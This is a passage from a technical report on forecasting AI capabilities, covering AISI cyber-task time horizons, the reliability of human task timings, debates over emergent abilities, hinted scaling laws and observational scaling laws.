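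The steeper line is steeper because newer models can use the extra tokens. If we start from the horizons of 2 and 14 hours and go back a year at the corresponding rates, both lines arrive at about five minutes, so the extra tokens would have made little difference to the best models then. Anyone who tests each new model with the same small budget will miss part of the improvement.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain, and the evidence supports the direction of the change much better than its size. In May, the longest task in AISI's cyber suite was 12 hours long, and without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate horizons. For the July estimates, it used a logistic fit with a penalty for extreme values, which gives a finite answer even when a model hardly ever fails. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by then, a 14-hour horizon lies beyond the data and depends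 partly on the penalty.

### How many tokens an hour of human work takes

AISI's power law relates tokens to human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Evaluators could use it to choose a token budget before running a test, but only if they know which quantity the exponent applies to. AISI's wording suggests that tokens grow as human time raised to that power, so a task that takes a human ten times as long would need 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

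AISI's examples don't fit this reading. In them, a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. An hour is 60 minutes, so with an exponent of at most 1, token use can rise at most 60-fold between the first two examples. But going from even 10,000 tokens to a million is a 100-fold increase. The table starts each relation at 5,000 tokens for a one-minute task and places The Last Ones at 20 hours.

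| | One minute | One hour | 20 hours | 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's figures | thousands | millions | at least 30 million | billions |
| Tokens grow as human time to the power 0.7 | 5,000 | 88,000 | 0.7 million | 1.2 million |
| Tokens grow in proportion to human time | 5,000 | 300,000 | 6 million | 12 million |
| Human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7 | 5,000 | 1.7 million | 125 million | 340 million |

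The last row comes closest to the examples, although it still falls short of billions for a 40-hour week. AISI's examples therefore make sense only if human time is the quantity that grows as a power of tokens:

$$t \propto T^{a}, \qquad a \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. Turned around, this means that tokens grow as human time to the power $1/a$, or 1.0 to 1.4, and a task ten times as long needs 10 to 27 times as many tokens. Even then, the examples fit only the lower part of the range, because at $a$ = 1 the two readings are the same. The Last Ones does not help to choose, since 30 million tokens is about five times what the proportional relation predicts and about a quarter of what the last row predicts.

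The matter is still not quite settled, because when points are scattered, the slope of a line that predicts tokens from human time and the slope of one that predicts human time from tokens aren't reciprocals. Their product is the squared correlation, which is less than 1. If the squared correlation is 0.6, both slopes could be 0.77. AISI might therefore have found an exponent below 1 in the direction its wording suggests, but chosen examples that don't lie on that line. Token caps would also lower this slope, since they exclude the long tasks that need the most tokens.

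AISI said that a technical paper would follow. This appears to be *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues. Its abstract gives no exponent for human time, but it does report that the number of tokens needed to complete a given task varies little from run to run on a logarithmic scale, which would explain why a task can have a typical token count. Until AISI publishes the formula, evaluators should plan with the reading that fits its examples. If that reading is wrong, they will have paid for tokens they didn't need, whereas a budget based on the other reading could end a run long before the model had a fair chance of completing the task.

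A single model's horizon also changes with its budget. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* describes a range in which the tokens a model needs for a task grow roughly in proportion to the hours people need, so the model's cost stays a constant fraction of the human cost. Beyond that range, each further gain takes increasing amounts of compute. The range extends to longer tasks for more capable models. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord replied that at low budgets the horizon rises faster than in proportion to compute, in some cases perhaps as its fifth power. Neither claim contradicts AISI's power law, which compares different tasks and uses the lowest-budget successful run by any model.

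### How good are the human times?

Horizons are only as accurate as the human times behind them. AISI timed people on just over a third of its cyber tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Later versions of METR's suite also lack measured times for some tasks, though for a smaller share. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that an expert set the time for 29% of the suite's 228 tasks because METR could not obtain valid measurements.

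Human time also depends on which attempts are counted. In the study by Kwa and colleagues, people succeeded in only 286 of the 558 timed attempts at the longer tasks, and the human time leaves out the failures. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a typical professional would succeed within an hour.

Human times also depend on who is being timed. When METR tested models on problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results fitted the contractors' times but were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) took human times from teams in a hacking competition and similarly found that the horizon changed with how highly a team had to rank to count as expert. An attacker who already knows a company's network may resemble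 a maintainer more than a contractor, in which case a model would save that attacker less time than its horizon suggests.

Kwa and colleagues answer part of this objection well. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, all horizons change by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. Even a tenfold error equals only 3.3 doublings, so at 4.7 months per doubling, it would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by about 16 months.

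Errors in the estimated task times can distort the growth trend if they differ between short and long tasks, and there is evidence that they sometimes do. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with estimated completion times, models' time horizons doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days when they fitted only models from 2024. They suspect that the SWE-bench Verified estimates were too short, especially for the easier tasks. Older models solve mostly easy tasks, so this would make their measured horizons too short and the growth since then look too fast.

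Real work is also less tidy than a test. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the model works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. This supports using the trend in the time horizon more than the horizon itself. The support is weaker for cyber, where the greatest source of messiness is a defender who responds, because AISI's tests have no active defenders.

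### When models reach the end of the scale

Evaluators can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks. If it completes every task up to 12 hours, the data fit any horizon longer than that. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. The upper limits on both models' estimated horizons are therefore very loose.

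Six tasks would be too few even without the ceiling, because another sample could contain long tasks that models find much harder. AISI also has few human completion times for the tasks it uses. The low token cap keeps horizons measurable by making the newest models fail more often, and AISI accepts that this understates what they can do. Measuring with this cap is a reasonable way to compare models but a poor way to estimate what an attacker could achieve, so AISI is building harder tests.

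Some researchers leave models near the ceiling out of the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* omits those with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, following METR's rule. This removes unreliable numbers, but because only high ones are removed, the fitted line may rise too slowly. It would be better to keep these models in the fit as censored results, recording only that their horizons are at least 16 hours.

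### Does each doubling mean the same amount of progress?

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 would then be as large a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm with a flexible curve $f$ that can only stay level or rise:

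$$\ln\frac{P_j(t)}{1-P_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$, and all models share $\beta$ and $f$. A more elaborate version also gives each task its own difficulty, which the researchers infer from how often each model solved it. This is item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the candidates' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

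The fitted curve was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In the flat part, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for models, so a small improvement can raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement. The new formulas also predicted results outside the fitted data better than a version of METR's formula in which all models have the same slope.

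Nguyen and Fithian show that equal growth in the horizon need not mean equal growth in ability, though they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. For software, this mainly affects the older models, because the relation between the two is close to straight again above 30 minutes. Cyber may be different, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon there falls in the range that was flat for software. AISI could repeat the analysis on its own tasks to check for a similar flat range.

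### What a horizon leaves out about failure

Ord suggested in 2025 that success rates might fall on longer tasks because a model has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, like a radioactive atom with a half-life. Later analyses, including one of his own, concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. If they are right, a model that gets through the early part of an attack would be increasingly likely to finish it.

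Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a horizon curve can't establish that a model's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the model has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks on average. For two-hour tasks, it completes 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, which averages to 41%. The second hour seems much safer than the first because most of the hard tasks have already failed, even though the hourly risk is constant within every task.

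Repeated runs can show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does, which is 41% of the time in the example. If both one-hour runs succeed more often than the two-hour run, the risk rises during a task, and if less often, it falls. The comparison assumes that runs are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task.

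Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling risk. For five frontier models in the first version of the suite, the results suggested a rising risk, if the assumptions hold. In the later version, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also offers another explanation: human time may be only a loose measure of difficulty for models. A model may then solve some one-hour tasks every time and others never, so repeated runs agree for reasons unrelated to when it fails. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths.

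Two findings are good evidence that tasks of the same length differ in success rate. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, when independent runs would give about 60%. He also cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If every task of the same length had the same success rate, it would be about five times shorter on a curve with $\beta$ = 1.

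The same time horizon can imply very different results from repeated attempts. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours might succeed half the time on every four-hour attack, so five independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. Or it might always succeed on half of those attacks and never on the others, in which case repetition adds nothing. An 80% horizon has the same ambiguity. Zhao reports a calculation by Moss that allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. This separated success on a typical task from average success across tasks, and changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. AISI could reduce the ambiguity by publishing success rates for each task along with the horizon.

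### A trend over time has many causes

Horizons rise with release date because developers improve their systems between releases. They may use more training compute, better data, new training methods or a scaffold that handles long runs better. A doubling time combines the effects of all these changes, so it can be used to forecast future horizons only if the overall rate of improvement stays the same.

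Release dates are also an imprecise record of when a model improved. For example, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower without a new model release. Jorgensen and colleagues found that new models become able to do tasks that are hard to predict from older models, so even an accurate forecast of the average may not show which attacks will become possible next.

A trend over time still helps a government decide how soon hospitals and power companies must improve their security. It is much less useful for predicting what would happen if a developer trained a model with ten times the compute, or if training slowed down. Those predictions require a graph whose horizontal axis shows the resource that changes, such as compute, instead of the date.

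## Training compute and abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A developer who plans to use ten times as much training compute can forecast the new model's loss quite well from smaller runs. Forecasting what the model will be able to do is harder, especially for the most hazardous tasks. Small models always score zero on those, so there is no trend to extend.

Suppose three models of increasing size each solve none of 256 problems. A steep logistic curve that reaches a 50% success rate at ten times the largest model's compute fits those zeros about as well as one that reaches it at a million times. This loss of information when nearly all scores are zero is called a floor effect. The models may have improved a lot from one size to the next, but their success rates were too low for 256 problems to reveal it. A developer who could perfectly forecast a planned model's loss still couldn't tell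 from these scores whether the model will be able to carry out a network attack.

### The case for sudden jumps

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples of abilities that larger models had and small models showed no sign of. (This Wei is not the first author of the cyber-agent study.) They called such abilities emergent and pointed out that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a graph, performance stays near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rises sharply.

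On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM, a model of similar design trained with about eight times as much compute, later succeeded. A safety argument that models of this design could not do the task would have seemed reasonable after GPT-3's result, but it would have been wrong.

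Some elicitation methods also worked only on large models. Asking LaMDA to reason step by step beat ordinary prompting only in versions trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. In one study, fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse, though other researchers soon got it to work on smaller models of a different design. An evaluator who finds no elicitation gap in a small model therefore can't assume that a larger one has none.

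Wei and colleagues also warned that the amount of compute at which an ability appears can change. Better training data may lower it, so later models may gain a dangerous ability at a level of compute that was safe for earlier ones.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

Wei and colleagues themselves noted that the jumps might come from scoring, because a test that gives credit only for an exactly correct answer can hide gradual improvement. On six of their tasks, the loss on correct answers was already falling at model sizes where accuracy was flat. They considered the scoring explanation incomplete, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where models don't have to write a long exact answer.

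*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that scoring could explain sudden jumps in ability. Suppose an answer has $n$ tokens, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent. The probability of an exactly correct answer is then $p^n$. As $p$ goes from 50% to 80% to 95%, the success rate on a five-token answer goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. The average number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, so a score that counts wrong tokens shows progress well before exact answers become common.

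Multiple-choice scoring can create a jump in another way, because a model gets credit only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 30% to 49% leaves the score at 0, while raising it from 49% to 51% changes the score to 1. If this probability crosses 50% on many questions at about the same model size, the benchmark score jumps.

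To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model gave exactly correct answers more often than chance. They tested only four models, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a gradual curve could look like a jump.

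They then examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the claimed cases used all-or-nothing scores, either exact match or multiple choice. That share would be high anyway if most tests used those scores, so comparing different scores on the same tests gives better evidence. On tests where LaMDA's performance seemed to jump under multiple-choice scoring, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

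### What is left of each view

Later experiments found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, using the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer. Both measures began to improve only once training loss fell below a certain level, just as accuracy did. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also found a jump in the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

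Chance during training also produces sharp differences between models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting values and other random choices. On an addition task, the results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure of error. A developer who trains one small model and sees no ability may therefore have had an unlucky run.

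In at least one case, the cause of a threshold is known. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. This shows that real thresholds exist, but not how common they are, because the problem is artificial.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, reported jumps. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations during a single training run. They do not yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

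A model can improve steadily while still scoring zero, and finer measurement can reveal some abilities before the model first succeeds, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue. But Wei and colleagues were right about the practical problem. An exploit with one wrong character usually fails, so an attacker gains little from having fewer wrong characters until the whole exploit works. Snell and colleagues point out that the measure that matters to policymakers may itself be all-or-nothing. A smooth measure is therefore useful for forecasting hazards only if someone can also work out when improvement on it will lead to complete successes.

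### How small errors add up over a long task

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has to complete many steps. Let each step fail with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, and suppose that a single failure ruins the task. The probability of completing $n$ steps is

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The 50% horizon, counted here in steps instead of human time, is the number of steps at which $P$ falls to one half.

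| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | effectively zero | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

A model that gets 95% of steps right has about an 84% chance of failing all 30 attempts at a 100-step task. If its successor gets 99% right, it will succeed in more than a third of its attempts. An evaluator who measured only complete successes would see an ability appear suddenly, but measuring single steps would show the error rate falling from 5% to 1%.

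Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use this model to explain why horizons grow so quickly. To find the number of steps that a model completes with probability $q$, set $P$ equal to $q$ and solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}$$

For $q$ = 0.5, this is about 0.69 divided by the error per step. The horizon is 69 steps at an error of 1% and 693 at 0.1%, so cutting the error to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long.

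Two models can seem to converge on one measure while the gap on another stays the same. Suppose one model has an error rate of 1% per step and another 0.1%. On a 10-step attack, they succeed about 90% and 99% of the time. If both error rates fall tenfold, the gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to less than 1, but the better model can still complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Fogelson and colleagues note that much of the harm from some abilities may come once a model can do a fixed task reliably, such as helping a user reproduce a software vulnerability. Developers with small budgets may eventually reach that level too, as hardware and training methods improve.

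The link to training compute is much less certain than the arithmetic. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that error falls as a power of compute, like reducible loss. With the Chinchilla exponent, halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute. If errors per step fell at this rate, going from GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes would have taken about 10²³ times as much compute. GPT-3's training run used only about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in total, so lower average loss can't explain the longer horizons in this way. Errors on the steps that matter must have fallen much faster than average loss, or models must have become better at recovering from errors.

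The assumption that one failed step ruins the task does not hold if an agent can correct its mistakes. An agent that makes mistakes in 5% of its steps but repairs four out of five of them has an effective error rate of 1%. Learning to make these repairs would raise its success rate on a 100-step task from 0.6% to 37%, even if it made as many mistakes as before.

The assumption that errors are independent is also unrealistic, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge for tokens. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its tasks and has a 2% error rate per step on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, not the 37% expected if every task had a 1% error rate. This kind of variation seems to matter in METR's data. If the error rate were the same everywhere, the 80% horizon would be about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues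 found that it was four to six times shorter. The step-error model explains why success can appear suddenly, but it isn't enough on its own to calculate the success rate of a real attack.

### Why laws based on loss also fail

Some researchers plot task scores against training loss instead of compute. This often works better, because models of different sizes with the same loss tend to have similar scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that this relation can hold across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenization, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. If a developer changes the data for the next model, the relation may not hold.

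To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure their loss on a common set of text. Lourie and colleagues show how much the comparison can depend on that text. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, models trained on a collection called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, when loss was measured on text from C4. The order reversed when loss was measured on computer code, even though the models and their answers were the same.

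In the best cases, accuracy follows the formula

$$y = ae^{cx} + b$$

where $x$ is perplexity, a measure of prediction error calculated from the loss, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. Only the minority of tasks that Lourie and colleagues found predictable followed a relation of this kind. Some of the others stayed flat and then rose along an S-shaped curve, which is the most dangerous pattern for a safety forecast because the flat part looks like evidence of inability.

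Failures of this kind may be partly avoidable. One set of models showed no trend on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, because it covered too little of the curve. A second set, with a wider range of losses, did show a trend. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques might overcome the difficulties, and that they may have missed biases shared by the two projects they examined. Evaluators of dangerous abilities usually have fewer comparable models than these projects did, so for now they have more reason to distrust a fitted line.

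### Predicting a jump by fine-tuning small models

When a model does no better than chance after ordinary prompting, fine-tuning can sometimes draw out enough ability to measure. Snell and colleagues used this to predict when a larger model would succeed without fine-tuning. Their method has four steps:

1. Take several versions of a small model, saved at different points during its training.
2. Fine-tune each version on the task, using different amounts of data.
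3. For each amount of data, find the training loss at which accuracy starts to rise.
4. Fit a curve to these points and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They describe accuracy with

$$\text{accuracy} = B + A\max\left(E(D) - L,\,0\right), \qquad E(D) = k(\ln D)^{a} + c$$

Here $L$ is the model's training loss, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters without brackets are fitted constants. Accuracy stays at the floor $B$ until the loss falls below $E(D)$, then rises linearly as the loss falls further. More fine-tuning data raises $E(D)$, so weaker models score above the floor.

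The test used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked its predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, general knowledge, common sense and grammar, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true value. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.)

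They then left out the strongest versions of the small model to see how early a prediction could succeed. Predictions succeeded up to 4.3 times ahead in training compute on MMLU and 3.9 times ahead on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 1.9 times ahead on CommonsenseQA and 2.3 on the grammar test. These figures are for the earliest successful predictions, and on GSM8K a slightly later one narrowly failed. A developer whose next run will use ten times the compute would need to predict further ahead than any of these.

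Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of the problems. They estimated that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size, so nobody can check the forecast. They predicted that the rise would start at a loss only 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, so an error of 0.1 nats, which counted as a success in their main test, could change the predicted size by a factor of two or more.

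For dangerous capabilities, the fine-tuned results are useful even without the extrapolation, because they show what attackers could get by fine-tuning published weights. But the method needs good examples of the dangerous task, which may be scarce or themselves hazardous. Snell and colleagues also caution that fine-tuning may help less with agents that have to combine many skills.

### Hinted scaling laws

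Another way to get small models off the floor is to give them part of the solution. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, turned each benchmark into a series of easier versions, with a hint level $H$ that controls how much help the model gets. At $H$ = 0 it is the original benchmark. They used three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation** shows the model the first part of a worked solution.
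- **Masking** shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
- **Logit mixing** combines the model's scores for each possible next token with those of a stronger model, the teacher.

The worked solutions left out the final answer, so the model couldn't simply copy it.

With masking and truncation, accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help and with model size, and extra help acted much like extra scale. van Adrichem and colleagues put both into one formula, written here with $x$ for the logarithm of training compute:

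$$P(x,H) = \max\left(F,\; B + \frac{A-B}{1+e^{-(\beta_1x+\beta_2H+\beta_3)}}\right)$$

$F$ is the score at the floor, $A$ and $B$ are the upper and lower limits of the S-shaped curve, and the three $\beta$ values set its position and steepness. The researchers fit the formula to small models at every hint level, then set $H$ to zero and $x$ to the compute of the larger model.

Suppose $A$ is 1, $B$ and $F$ are zero, and the three $\beta$ values are 2, 6 and −47. A model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP then scores 0.09% without help, 2% at $H$ = 0.5 and 27% at $H$ = 1. With 10²¹ FLOP and $H$ = 1, the score is 73%. Researchers can estimate from the scores with help how much accuracy depends on help and on compute, even though the scores without help are too low to measure. Full help raises the score as much as a 1,000-fold increase in compute, so the formula predicts 27% without help at 10²³ FLOP.

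The main test used Delphi, a series of open models trained by the same recipe with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, Delphi models scored near zero below about 10²² FLOP. When shown a solution with half the words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7%.

The largest model solved 25.9% of the problems. With logit mixing, the hinted law fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, predicted this score to within 3 percentage points. A standard law fitted to the same models' unhinted scores was 13 points too low. Adding models up to 10²² FLOP reduced that error only to 12 points.

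Much of the accuracy came from repeating the training runs. For every level of compute except the largest, van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the results of three models trained with different random seeds. Across nine choices of which small models to fit, the average error was 3.3 points with all the seeds and 10.2 points with only one seed per level. This fits the evidence that chance can decide whether a single run learns a skill, and it means that a good forecast requires more training runs.

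They also tested four families of released models, three Qwen and one Gemma, on competition mathematics and on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Across these families and Delphi, hinting cut the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, the standard law, fitted to only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, predicted a score close to 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

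The standard law is a weak baseline here because a few scores near zero put almost no constraint on what the fitted curve predicts. A stronger baseline predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. On Delphi, it also had large errors, of 16 to 24 points, when it used only small models, because the second step was still fitted only to scores near zero. Adding stronger models from other sources fixed the second step, but small errors in the predicted loss still caused large errors in accuracy.

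A hint is informative only if it helps more capable models more. If every model simply receives the right answer in 30% of cases, all those that would otherwise score zero score 30%, so the scores don't show which model is closer to succeeding.

The choice of hint also affects the forecast. On Delphi, when the target was more than ten times beyond the fitted models, masking forecasts were too low and truncation forecasts were too high. Their average did well because the errors partly cancelled, which may not happen on another task. Logit mixing did better on Delphi, but in one Qwen family, smaller models followed the teacher more readily and so outscored larger ones at intermediate hint levels.

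Hints can also help evaluators compare weak models with fewer attempts. On competition mathematics, one hinted attempt per problem ranked seven models that scored below 1% about as accurately as five ordinary attempts did. This could save money on expensive tests. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one run on an AISI cyber range costs $3,000 to $5,000 for a frontier model. But the right ranking depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. On Humanity's Last Exam, the weak models' ranking by success on a single attempt was almost unrelated to their ranking by success on at least one of 50 attempts.

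Hinted scaling laws are the most promising method so far for forecasting abilities that small models don't visibly have, but van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and general knowledge. They recommend trying it on safety evaluations. A typical error of 4 percentage points is acceptable when the true success rate is 26%, but when the true rate is 2%, it could lead a developer to expect no successes, even though 2% is high enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

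For a cyber attack, a hint could be the first part of a successful attack, which the model then has to finish. Like the milestone tests at Google DeepMind, this could underestimate models that find other routes. It also requires a known solution, so it can't forecast an attack that nobody has worked out.

AISI could test the idea on The Last Ones by starting older models partway through the attack, fitting a curve to the results, and checking whether it predicts how often newer models finish the attack unaided. Fitting that curve against training compute would be difficult. Delphi was the only family in the study designed as a scaling series on one training recipe. Commercial models change recipe between generations, and their developers often don't disclose the training compute, so outside evaluators would need another measure of how capable each model is.

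## Predicting hazardous abilities from general ability

Few evaluators can afford to train a scaling series like Delphi. Existing model families are little help because most come in only three to five sizes. But developers have released hundreds of models, and researchers have tested many of them on the same benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. An evaluator can combine these results into a general-ability score for each model and use it in place of training compute. If a hazardous ability rises predictably with the score, the evaluator can estimate that ability even for a model whose developer discloses nothing about its training.

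### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, developed this method. They assumed that model families differ in how much ability they get from a given amount of compute, but that models with the same general abilities do about equally well on a new task, whichever family they belong to. The method has four steps:

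1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each standard benchmark. Ruan and colleagues used 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks.
2. Reduce the columns to a few principal components. A principal component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores, with weights that capture as much as possible of the variation between models. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation and was roughly a general average. Two more, which mainly reflected reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.
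3. Within each family, fit a straight line that relates the component to the logarithm of training compute.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates the components to success on the target task, using all the families together.

With a single component $S$, the two fitted relations for a model $m$ in family $f$ are

$$S_m = \theta_f\log_{10}C_m + \nu_f, \qquad P_m = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta S_m+\alpha)}}$$

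Here $C_m$ is the training compute and $P_m$ is the success rate on the target task. Each family has its own $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for all families. Someone who already has a model's benchmark scores can skip the third step, so the method also works for commercial models.

In this invented example, an evaluator has two models from each of two families and uses the plain average of two benchmark scores as the general ability score.

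| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Knowledge | Mathematics | General score | Cyber tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-small | 10²² | 40 | 20 | 30 | 5% |
| A-large | 10²³ | 50 | 30 | 40 | 12% |
| B-small | 10²² | 46 | 34 | 40 | 12% |
| B-large | 10²³ | 55 | 45 | 50 | 27% |

Both families gain 10 points of general score for each tenfold increase in compute, but family B scores 10 points higher than family A at any given compute. One logistic curve, with $\beta$ = 0.1 and $\alpha$ = −6, fits all four cyber results. A new family B model with 10²⁴ FLOP should have a general score of 60 and solve 50% of the cyber tasks, while a family A model with the same compute should score 50 and solve 27%. A curve fitted to compute alone would predict 38% for both, which is too low for family B and too high for family A.

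Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting stronger ones on four tasks where abilities had seemed to appear suddenly. For two of these tasks, they fitted it to 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 model and tested it on 30 larger ones. For the other two, both arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that because many of the smaller models were already close to perfect. The general-ability components predicted the larger models' performance much more accurately than compute did. They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up well when they later checked them against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

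They also predicted how well models would act as agents, which resembles a cyber attack more than answering questions does. On two collections of agent tasks, they accurately predicted the performance of the best models from weaker ones, and the programming benchmark had a large weight in both predictions. But they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other, so this is much weaker evidence than the results for the 20 later models.

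Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, so an evaluator could apply the method to a new biology or cyber hazard test by running the test on only a dozen existing models. Some of these models must succeed at least occasionally, though, to avoid a floor effect.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal components work best when every model has taken every test. That rarely happens over several years, because old benchmarks become too easy and researchers stop using them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks. If some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

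Epoch AI uses item-response theory, the method that Nguyen and Fithian applied to time horizons. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$P_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

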